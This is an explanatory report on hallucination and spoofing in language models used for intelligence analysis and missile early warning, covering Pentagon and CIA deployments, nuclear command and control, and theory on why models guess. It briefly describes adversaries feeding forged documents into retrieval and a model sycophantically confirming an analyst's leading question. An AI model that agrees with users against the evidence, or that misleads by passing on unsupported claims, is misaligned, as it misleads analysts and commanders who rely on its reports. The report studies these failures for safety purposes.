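# Hallucination, spoofing and opaque reasoning in language models used for intelligence and early warning

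## How language models are used in intelligence and early warning

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. Intelligence services and armed forces use language models to summarise reports, translate documents and draft assessments. The Pentagon is also looking for AI software that would merge sensor readings and intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of missile and space threats. Such software would be used for early warning, which means detecting and assessing a possible attack, especially a missile launch, in time to respond.

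A language model can hallucinate, which means it presents as fact a statement that is false or that its sources do not support, even though nobody has tampered with anything. An adversary can also spoof the system by supplying false or crafted input so that it reaches a wrong conclusion. Either failure would be less worrying if an operator could see why the model gave its answer. At present that is difficult, because the model computes its answer using billions of numbers that no one set by hand.

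### From input to text

Software first cuts the input into tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "launch" is usually one token, and a rare ship's name may take several. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the network passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic in which every position takes in information from the positions before it. At the end comes a probability for each token in the vocabulary. If $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ are the tokens so far, the model computes

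$$P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

and the software picks one token from that distribution, either the most probable or one drawn by weighted chance. It adds the token to the input and runs the whole computation again, until a token that marks the end comes up.

Given the unfinished sentence "Tuesday's satellite images show two", a language model might assign "ships" a probability of 0.3 and "missiles" 0.04 (the numbers are invented). It will produce such a distribution, and output one of the continuations, even if its input contains no satellite image. The 0.3 measures how well "ships" continues the text, given the model's training, and not the probability that ships were there.

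Training sets the numbers inside the network, called parameters. Developers first adjust them on very large text collections so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. They then train the model further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, so that it follows instructions and solves problems. Many recent models also produce intermediate reasoning before the answer, known as a chain of thought, which they generate by the same procedure as the answer itself.

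A language model answers a question using its parameters and its context, which consists of the tokens in the current input. Yesterday's radar log can inform the answer only if someone adds it to the context, which has a limited size. Retrieval automates this step. A search program compares the question with passages in a document store, usually using lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and adds the closest matches to the context. This changes the model's input but not how it generates each token. The search can also add passages from a false document if they closely match the question.

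Language models process images much as they process text. An encoder divides a picture into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers like those the model uses for tokens. The model then generates text based on both the image and any accompanying text. It can describe a satellite photograph fluently, but nothing in this process ensures that each claim in the description matches something in the picture.

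### Classifiers, trackers and their errors

The software long in use on radar and infrared data does a narrower job. A classifier scores a radar return or a patch of an infrared image against a fixed set of labels, such as missile, aircraft or background clutter. A tracker links detections over time. It uses an object's estimated position and speed to predict where it should appear next, then corrects the estimate by comparing the prediction with the new measurement. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, illustrates the difference for its staff by saying that traditional AI might sort documents by topic, while generative AI can write a new document on that topic. Its Maven programme, which NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes, uses the narrower kind of AI to find, classify and track objects in images and to point analysts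 to unusual activity.

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so it can mistake a decoy for a warhead but cannot invent a motive for the launch or cite a report that does not exist. It may well be a neural network that is as hard to interpret as a language model, but testers can run it on labelled examples and count its mistakes. To check a paragraph of text, someone has to separate the claims and compare each one with the evidence.

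Counting mistakes requires a few terms. A false alarm is an alarm when the event has not happened, and a missed detection is an event without an alarm. The two trade off against each other, since a detector produces a score and its operators choose the threshold at which the score becomes an alarm. If they lower the threshold they miss fewer attacks and get more false alarms. The base rate is how often the event occurs among all the cases examined, and it matters more than most people expect. Let $h$ be the share of real attacks that trigger an alarm, $f$ the share of harmless cases that do, and $b$ the base rate. Then

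$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises an alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases, and suppose one case in 10,000 is an attack. In 10,000 cases it will raise about one true alarm and about 100 false ones, so about 1 per cent of its alarms will be real attacks. Engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one in 10,000 harmless cases for half of the alarms to be real. Missile attacks make up far less than one in 10,000 of the events that warning sensors detect, and warning systems have raised false alarms of nuclear attack before.

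### From sensor or document to decision

William Martin, a US counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, says in *ai and expertise* that decision-makers delegate their senses and their "sense-making" to an intelligence service. They do so because they cannot watch a foreign missile site or sit in on another government's deliberations. During collection, the service gathers satellite photographs, intercepted messages, reports from human agents, and open-source material, which is whatever anyone can lawfully obtain. During processing, it translates, transcribes and sorts this material. Analysts then compare the pieces, judge what they mean and write a finished report for a commander or policymaker, who will rarely see the raw material.

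A language model can do part of the work at every stage after collection, and the stage affects who could notice a mistake. If the model adds an unsupported sentence to a draft assessment, the analyst can still check it against the sources. An invented phrase in a translation is harder to catch, because an analyst who does not know the language will take it for evidence.

Missile warning has fewer steps, and they must all be completed within minutes. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars pick up the objects in flight. Tracking software estimates where they came from and where they are heading. Officers then assess whether the event is real and whether it is a threat. They check whether the satellites and radars agree, because the two work on different physical principles and are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. If the threat looks serious,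 the officers call a conference of senior commanders, which can bring in the president.

*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer on the systems through which leaders control nuclear forces, describes decision-support systems that combine sensor data, intelligence reports and live communications into one picture for commanders. A written report that an adversary has dispersed its missile forces can therefore change how an officer interprets an ambiguous radar track, so a language model that processes only written reports can still affect a warning.

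### What is in use

The largest known deployment is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the War Department, launched it on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini (War Department, 2025). DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) reports that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, promised it to three million employees, service members and contractors, and named organisational work, intelligence and warfighting as its main uses. The department claimed in its launch announcement that retrieval and a connection to Google Search ensure reliable outputs and dramatically reduce the risk of hallucination, but it published no error rate to support this.

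Use of GenAI.mil has grown fast. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September 2026 that 1.7 million people had used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day, compared with roughly 80,000 users of generative AI when the administration took office (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher number the next day, but the two figures may not count the same thing. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) reports that OpenAI's and xAI's models were added to the platform, which Harper dates to August 2026. Staff have also used the platform to build about 100,000 agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a multi-step task.

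Much of this use is office work, but some of it is close to early warning. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said his team built a "Spot Report Agent" for the officials guarding the football World Cup. He said it cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures measure speed, and it would also be useful to know how many of the 90-second reports were correct.

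At its launch, GenAI.mil was cleared for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Mazol said the Pentagon would later put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes too. So the well-documented mass use takes place below the classification level at which most finished intelligence circulates.

CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to produce its first intelligence report without human involvement, and that AI "co-workers" would be part of all its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The assistants are meant to help draft assessments, verify findings and spot trends, while people make the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all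 analysis platforms*, which cites Politico. If the same model both drafts and verifies an assessment, it may miss errors in the check for the same reasons it made them in the draft.

Machine-made intelligence products were already circulating before that. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of NGA, said in June 2025 that his agency labels such products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and sends them out with no human involved in the process, Breaking Defense reported. The label covers machine output in general, and much of it may come from image classifiers rather than language models.

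The AI publicly known to be in service for missile warning is of older kinds than language models. *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025) reports that the US Space Force accepted a new ground system called FORGE for operational use on 23 September 2025. An executive of SciTec, the contractor, said that FORGE uses machine learning along with new image processing and signal detection. He said its greater sensitivity lets crews detect more and stealthier threats sooner, but gave no figures. Greater sensitivity reduces missed detections, but it also raises false alarms unless the software gets better at telling missiles from other heat sources.

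### What the Pentagon is seeking

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed an AI strategy for the whole department. The strategy set up seven lead projects (Department of War, 2026). One is GenAI.mil, now "at all classification levels". Another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hegseth ordered that new models reach users within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for purchases.

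He also listed testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That argument may be acceptable for office software, but it creates a difficulty for intelligence work, because an error rate applies only to the model and task on which it was measured. If the model changes every few months, evaluators have to measure again each time, and the 30-day rule limits how long they can take before release. The same memo calls for benchmarks of "model objectivity", but these address ideological tuning rather than fidelity to evidence.

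The most direct request for AI in warning is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call to companies from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The deadline is 24 September 2026. DIU wants software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. The software should tell closely spaced objects apart, identify the actor or platform behind an event, and keep models of weapons performance up to date. Its alerts must carry confidence scores, and its outputs must show "transparent reasoning", where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since.

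The software must display data or answer a query within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. DIU does not ask anyone to reach a decision in that time. At the peak rate in the call, about five gigabytes a minute, some 400 megabytes would arrive in five seconds, and nobody can look through that before the alert appears. An operator who doubts an alert has to rely on the confidence score, the stated reasoning and the provenance record, so their accuracy matters a good deal.

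DIU wants the alerts to support an analyst in the loop (who takes part in each decision), a human "on the loop" (who supervises and can step in) and automated workflows. It also asks for machine-to-machine connections that drive automated command-and-control processes. These processes could be as modest as turning a second sensor towards an object, but the text sets no limit on them. Vendors must provide documentation so that the government can evaluate their models and data. DIU lists a demonstrated ability to validate performance against realistic test cases only as a "differentiator", a quality that would favour one bid over another.

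It is unclear whether such an engine would include a language model. DIU names computer vision, predictive analytics, semantic technologies and knowledge graphs (databases of entities and the relations between them), and ExecutiveGov (2026) and Military Times give no further detail on this. The engine would need to convert written intelligence reports into a form that software can correlate with radar tracks. A language model is an obvious candidate for that task, but its use here is an inference. No contract award appears to have been made public as of early October 2026.

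### Nuclear warning and human control

The public record on nuclear warning is thin, and informed people interpret it differently. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated. They cite General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, who in 2025 called AI "central" to modernising nuclear command and control. They also cite agreements that let national laboratories try out OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on nuclear questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop with 30 specialists, is more cautious. It reports that the United States uses "classic", rule-based AI to fuse data from several command centres for tactical warning, but leaves unclear whether anyone is considering generative AI. Participants also thought much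 of the existing system was too old to support AI in operations soon.

The evidence better supports the cautious reading, because a laboratory testing a model on nuclear questions does not show that a warning centre depends on one. Language models seem more likely to affect warning indirectly, by being deployed on secret networks and helping to write intelligence reports that inform the assessment of a warning. Saltini and colleagues also note that many of the systems involved serve both conventional and nuclear missions, so a tool bought for one can end up being used for the other.

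Governments have mostly addressed the last step in the chain, the decision to use nuclear weapons. Four of the five major nuclear powers have made political statements that humans should control this decision, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022, and China joined the United States in a similar statement in November 2024. Russia has not made such a statement. General Cotton promised that human judgement would remain the final authority.

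A president can keep that authority while knowing nothing about the supposed attack beyond a machine-made summary. The 2022 US commitment goes a little further, requiring a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing a presidential decision as well as executing it. But it does not specify what that person must check, or whether reading a model's output and passing it on would meet the requirement. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to these systems. They were more concerned about AI output meant to support a rapid decision, which nobody can check first, than about output that people have time to validate.

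## What hallucination is and why models produce it

A language model hallucinates when it presents a false or unsupported statement as fact without any attacker's involvement. Hallucinations include two kinds of error, which need different checks. A source error is a statement that contradicts the documents in the model's input or that they don't support. A fact error is a statement that is false about the world, even if the documents support it.

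Researchers call these faithfulness and factuality hallucinations, a division that *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) set out for language models. Some papers still use the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". In *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source document and an extrinsic one adds something the source cannot confirm. But *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses "extrinsic" for gaps in what a model learned during training. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) had already noted that the criteria differ from task to task, so two published hallucination rates may measure different things.

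*The Map of Misbelief* also gives an example of one failure without the other. The input gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the input. That answer is better for someone who only wants to know about Google, but an intelligence analyst may be worse off, because the document's mistake could itself be informative and the analyst will now believe that the document supports a date that came only from the model's training.

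### The manifest example

Suppose an analyst gives a model four short documents about an invented freighter, the *Marit Holm*, and asks for a summary.

- The cargo manifest lists 40 crates of ball bearings and four steel cylinders "for industrial use", addressed to a brewery supplier.
- A ship-spotter's post says that the *Marit Holm* docked at Pier 4 on Tuesday.
- A second post says that army lorries were at Pier 4 on Wednesday.
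- In an intercepted message, a shipping clerk writes that the cylinders are "possibly for the Karsa works", an invented factory that makes rocket motors.

Cylinders of this size could be brewing tanks or rocket-motor casings, and nothing in the documents settles which.

If the summary adds a guidance unit to the ship's cargo, the model has invented an item. This is a source error, and also a fact error if no such unit was aboard. An invented item is the easiest kind of error to catch, since a search of the four documents for "guidance" finds nothing.

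Now suppose the summary describes the manifest as listing four rocket-motor casings, when the manifest lists "steel cylinders". The summary misreports the manifest even if the cylinders turn out to be casings. An image classifier makes a similar mistake when it labels a photographed tank "casing", but its label is not a claim about a document. A language model can also misclassify in this way if asked only to choose between the two labels. When it writes the wrong label into a sentence about what the manifest contains, it also produces a hallucination.

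A smaller change can do more damage. "The cylinders are for the Karsa works" drops only the word "possibly" from the clerk's message, but that turns a rumour into a finding. This is a source error because it presents as settled something the source left open. If the model had written "the clerk's message suggests that the cylinders are going to Karsa", it would have drawn an inference, perhaps an overconfident one given the brewery supplier on the manifest, but one that a reader could see and argue with. The difference between an inference and a source error is small, and people checking summaries will sometimes disagree about which one a sentence contains.

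The summary might also include the sentence "Posts report that army lorries collected the ship's cargo on Wednesday." One post mentions the ship and the other mentions lorries, but neither mentions cargo leaving the pier. A quick check for invented names will miss the error because every word in the sentence traces back to some document. Analysts want such a tool to combine reports, and a human analyst might well suspect the same thing from the same posts. But the analyst would record it as a judgement, not as something two witnesses reported, as the model did.

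Finally, suppose that an adversary forged the second post and there were no lorries. The summary "a post reports army lorries at Pier 4 on Wednesday" is still accurate, so it is not a hallucination. The adversary has spoofed the system, and even a model perfectly faithful to its documents would pass on the forgery. Some definitions are broader. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, a set of lecture notes by Horokh and Rizzo (2026), defines hallucination as "false information that a language model outputs", which would include a plain statement that the lorries were there. That statement does contain a source error, separate from the forgery, because the model left out "a post reports" and so presented a stranger's claim as an observation.

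### Failures that look similar

A summary can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. If it does not mention that the cylinders are addressed to a brewery supplier, the reader misses the innocent explanation. Checking each sentence of the summary against the documents will not reveal the omission. The checker has to go through each document and see whether its main points appear in the summary.

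Whether out-of-date information leads to a hallucination depends on where the model got it. If the shipper amended the manifest on Monday and the model accurately summarised last week's version, the summary is sound even though the document is out of date. If the model adds from its training that a certain company owns the ship, and the company sold it last month, the model has made a factual error because its training data is out of date. *HuDEx* (2025) lists outdated training data among the sources of hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, argues for separating hallucination from low factuality in general. The ownership error supports that distinction, because the model is faithfully repeating what used to be true. A newer document would fix this error but might not stop the model from inventing a guidance unit.

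A model's tendency to agree with the user can trigger a hallucination. Suppose an analyst types, "These are the casings we have been expecting, aren't they?" and the model answers yes. The documents don't support that answer, so it meets the definition of hallucination, but the wording of the question pushed the model towards it. A neutral question might have drawn a neutral answer.

The model would be deliberately deceiving the reader only if it contained the information that the cylinders are tanks and output "casings" in order to mislead. Readers cannot distinguish this from an error by the output alone, since the words are the same in both cases. The causes below produce false statements without any aim to mislead.

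### From judging statements to generating them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of those causes. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if known. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Some researchers call this pattern confabulation, meaning an arbitrary answer that changes when the question is repeated.

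Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that even a model trained only on true text will generally generate some false text. They do this by showing that a model that is bad at recognising valid statements must also be bad at generating them.

Take all plausible texts and divide them into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training text, which by assumption contains no errors, and let $\hat{p}$ be the distribution the model has learned. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

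$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$$

Now set a quiz in which half of the items are valid texts drawn from $p$ and half are errors drawn at random, all equally likely. The model can take this quiz without further training. Mark a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and mark it "error" otherwise. Call the share of wrong marks $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, for "is it valid". The theorem says that

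$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. More exactly, it is the difference between the total probability that $\hat{p}$ and $p$ give to the texts above the threshold.

The proof covers the two ways to lose marks in the quiz. The first is to accept an error. Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the quiz, but the model generates any error above the threshold with a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, over twice that share. The second is to reject a valid text. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up a share $r$ of the training text, and so $r/2$ of the quiz. The model then gives everything below the threshold a total probability within $\delta$ of $r$. Valid texts can account for little of that, because there are at most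 $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest must go to errors.

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose a model has to state the day of the year on which a shipyard launched the *Marit Holm*, has never seen the date, and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. One answer is valid and 364 are errors. Each day gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date in the quiz, including the right one, and gets half of the quiz wrong. No answer is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero, and the bound on the error rate is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364}$, or about 99.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7 per cent.

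The theorem's conditions limit its use to an analyst. There must be many more wrong answers than right ones, or the second term makes the bound too weak to be useful. The theorem describes a model after pretraining, before developers have trained it to follow instructions or to admit doubt. It also requires $\delta$ to be small, which is a weak form of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often a statement is right. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because if the texts above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would improve the model's training score. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after the later stages of training.

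Real training text contains mistakes and conspiracy theories, which models also learn. The bound assumes error-free text, so real error rates should be higher than it.

### Facts seen once

The bound implies that a model will produce errors where it is bad at telling valid statements from errors. A model that has seen enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out someone's birthday if the training text does not contain it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to sorting photographs of pets by the pet's birthday, which no algorithm could learn to do however many photographs it had.

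For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the training text alone. They divide the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once by the number of training examples to get the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions.

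Facts that occur only once in the training text help predict a model's errors because they indicate how many similar facts do not occur at all, which the model has to guess. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Someone logging ships in a harbour can get a good estimate of the chance that the next ship will be new to the log by taking the share of entries for ships logged only once. If many ships have been logged only once, there are probably many more that have not been logged yet.

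The precise statement has more correction terms than the 20 per cent example suggests. With $N$ training examples, and with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $m$ is the number of wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. For dates, $2/m$ is about half a percentage point. The last term depends heavily on the amount of data. With a million examples it is about 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20 per cent guarantees an error rate of only about 8 per cent, even if $\delta$ is zero. With a billion examples it shrinks to half a point and the guarantee rises to 19 per cent. The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, and that there is only one way to write it. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in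 *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, cites later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely bear out the relationship.

Much of what intelligence services want to know appears in few documents, if any. The name of a harbour master in a small port, or the previous owner of a particular freighter, may be in a single registry entry or nowhere. Models rarely get the capital of France wrong, but that fact appears in countless documents. A model's record on general-knowledge questions is therefore likely to overstate its accuracy on intelligence questions.

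Rarity does not explain every hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles tend to appear many times in training text because other writers list and cite them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. They use letter counting to show the same weakness. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the question contained everything needed to find the correct answer, 1. The model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as single letters, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of thought, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Other errors arise because a problem is too hard to compute, or because the input looks unlike anything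 in training. The abbreviations in a shipping manifest could easily cause errors of the last kind.

### Why guessing survives later training

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce hallucination. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, said there was no reason in principle why this could not bring the rate down to zero. He and his co-authors attribute the remaining hallucination to the way the field scores models.

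Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If it guesses, it earns 0.3 points on average, and if it abstains it earns 0. Guessing wins, and would still win at 1 per cent. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs three points. The guess now earns

$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$$

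and abstaining, still worth 0, is much better. In general, with a penalty of $L$ for errors, a guess pays only if the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. For a penalty of 3 that is 75 per cent. (The 2025 paper pairs 75 per cent with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a grading model to score answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers who want to score well on these benchmarks therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess.

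OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 52 per cent. The older model therefore scores two points higher on accuracy. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost three, the older model would score −201 per hundred questions and the newer one −56, though neither model was told of any penalty when it answered.

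In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether four leading models of the previous year (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) would guess less when told the stakes. Each prompt stated how much credit an abstention would earn, and the models abstained more as the credit rose. But at the settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four had negative scores, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. An instruction to be careful is easy to add to any military tool, but evidently it is not enough to stop models from guessing too often.

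It is less certain how much benchmarks are to blame, since they may be only one of the things that determine how models are scored in training. Companies don't have to train their models on a leaderboard's scoring rule, and in OpenAI's own example, a developer gave up two points of accuracy to cut errors by about two thirds. There is better evidence that scoring affects how often a model guesses. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that added a reward for "I don't know" during training. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

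### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several papers claim to prove that hallucination can never be eliminated. The best known, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), assumes a function $f$ that gives the one correct output for every possible input. It defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of $f$ on at least one input.

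Their proof uses diagonalisation, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list every model, at every stage of its training, as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ and every input as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. They then construct $f$ so that its output on $s_0$ differs from that of $h_0$, its output on $s_1$ differs from that of $h_1$, and so on, which makes every model wrong on at least one input. If $f$ is instead constructed so that its output on each $s_n$ differs from those of all the models from $h_0$ to $h_n$, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

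The proof is valid, but it assumes a lot. It defines truth as a function $f$, constructed after the models are given so that each of them gets something wrong. This shows that no model can be right in every possible world, but leaves open whether a model could be right about the facts of this one. Each input also has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless $f$ happens to give that answer. Nor does the proof establish how often models hallucinate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that infinitely many inputs can still be a vanishing share of those anyone will ever type. It also points out that another well-known proof, based on the impossibility of predicting whether every program will halt, is essentially a diagonal argument too.

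*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the theorem to conclude that models cannot correct themselves and therefore need outside aids such as retrieval. Retrieval may be a good idea, but the theorem is a poor argument for it. A model combined with a search program and a fixed document store is also a computable function, so the theorem applies to the combination too.

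Kalai and Vempala's earlier proof, from 2024, is more informative because it deals with hallucination rates, but it defines hallucination unusually broadly. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a "fact" in their framework is anything the source of the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if it produces any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Intelligence assessments are meant to say things that no document yet says, so this definition would count even good assessments as hallucinations.

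Kalai and colleagues respond to all these proofs by pointing out that a model can abstain. A program that answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Their own theorem allows for this. If the training text answers 90 per cent of questions and a model abstains on every question, the model's error rate is zero, and the bound still holds because $\delta$, the measure of miscalibration, has risen to 0.9. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models that remain calibrated.

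This answers the claim that hallucination is strictly unavoidable, but no one would use the program in the example. The harder question is how much a model can do without hallucinating. The 2025 paper cites theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues, who showed that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. An analyst's tool that abstained whenever the documents were ambiguous would give no assessment of the cylinders.

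Abstaining is also riskier in a warning centre than in a quiz. SimpleQA gives no penalty for it, but a warning system that says nothing about a real attack has missed it. Suppose an ambiguous radar track has a 1 per cent chance of being a missile, and assign a penalty of 10 to a false alarm, 1,000 to a missed attack and 2 to asking an officer to look. These numbers are invented, and no one could defend exact ones. The average penalty is 9.9 for raising the alarm and 10 for staying silent, so referring the track to the officer is best. But if the referral arrives too late for the officer to look, abstaining has the same result as silence, and its penalty rises from 2 to at least 10. An engine that must respond within five seconds, as the Pentagon's request for space-threat software requires, can send doubtful cases to people faster than they can examine them.

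Abstaining loses less information if the model can do it one claim at a time. The model can still usefully report "Four steel cylinders, purpose unclear" or "the two posts do not say whether cargo left the pier". Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as alternatives to "I don't know". But a model that avoids errors by leaving out whatever it is unsure of may omit the clerk's message about Karsa altogether, and the analyst would not know that anything was missing.

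### Recalling facts and summarising documents

These causes affect some tasks more than others. The argument about facts that appear only once in the training text applies to recall, where the answer has to come from the model's parameters. If the analyst asks who owned the *Marit Holm* in 2019 and supplies no documents, the model depends on its training text, which may contain nothing about an obscure ship.

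Summarising is different, because the facts are in the input. If the manifest is in the prompt, it does not matter how often the training text mentioned the *Marit Holm*. A model can also learn a general way to judge whether a summary agrees with a manifest, whereas it has to learn each birthday separately. Kalai and colleagues extend their theorem to models that respond to prompts, which can contain documents. But the theorem gives no usable number here, because nobody can list all the good and bad summaries of four documents the way they can list the one right and 364 wrong answers for a launch date.

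The remaining causes still apply. A model may represent the documents badly, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the letters of a word, and lose track of which post mentioned the lorries. It may favour a continuation that was common in training over the one the manifest supports. In text about missile factories, "rocket-motor" is followed far more often by "casings" than by "brewing tanks". If the analyst asks for the recipient, the cargo and the likely purpose, a model trained to guess when it lacks an answer may also supply a purpose that the documents don't establish.

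Retrieval turns some recall questions into summarising questions. This supplies the missing fact if the search finds the right registry entry. Kalai and colleagues point out that when it does not, accuracy scoring still rewards a guess, and that search does not help with errors like the miscounted letters. They also leave out errors that cannot be judged from the prompt and the answer alone, such as a reply about mobile phones to someone who meant landlines. The question of whether the cylinders are tanks or casings is much like this, because it depends on facts that are in none of the four documents. A more faithful model could only make it clearer that those facts are missing.

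Longer summaries are more likely to contain an error. If each claim has a 99 per cent chance of being faithful to the source and errors occur independently, a summary with 50 claims has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one error. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) warns that hallucinated summaries may be catastrophic in armed conflict if they inform senior decisions. It also reports that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of open-source material.

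Source errors are easier to check because the analyst already has the sources. An analyst who doubts the sentence about the lorries can open the two posts and see that neither mentions cargo. Checking the name of the ship's former owner means finding a registry first, which may be hard if the model guessed because the fact is rare.

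## How often models misreport the evidence they are given

Several groups have counted how often models misreport a text they are given. Most ask the model to summarise the text or answer a question from it, then compare the output with the text. The results vary widely between tests.

### Summarising supplied documents

Vectara, which sells retrieval software and hallucination detectors, runs the best-known leaderboard for hallucination in summaries. It replaced its test set in late 2025 because the leading models had similar scores near the top. The new set has about 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, on subjects including law, medicine and sport. The longest articles are 32,000 tokens. About half the texts are simple, such as magazine articles, and the rest are harder, such as a page from an electronics manual.

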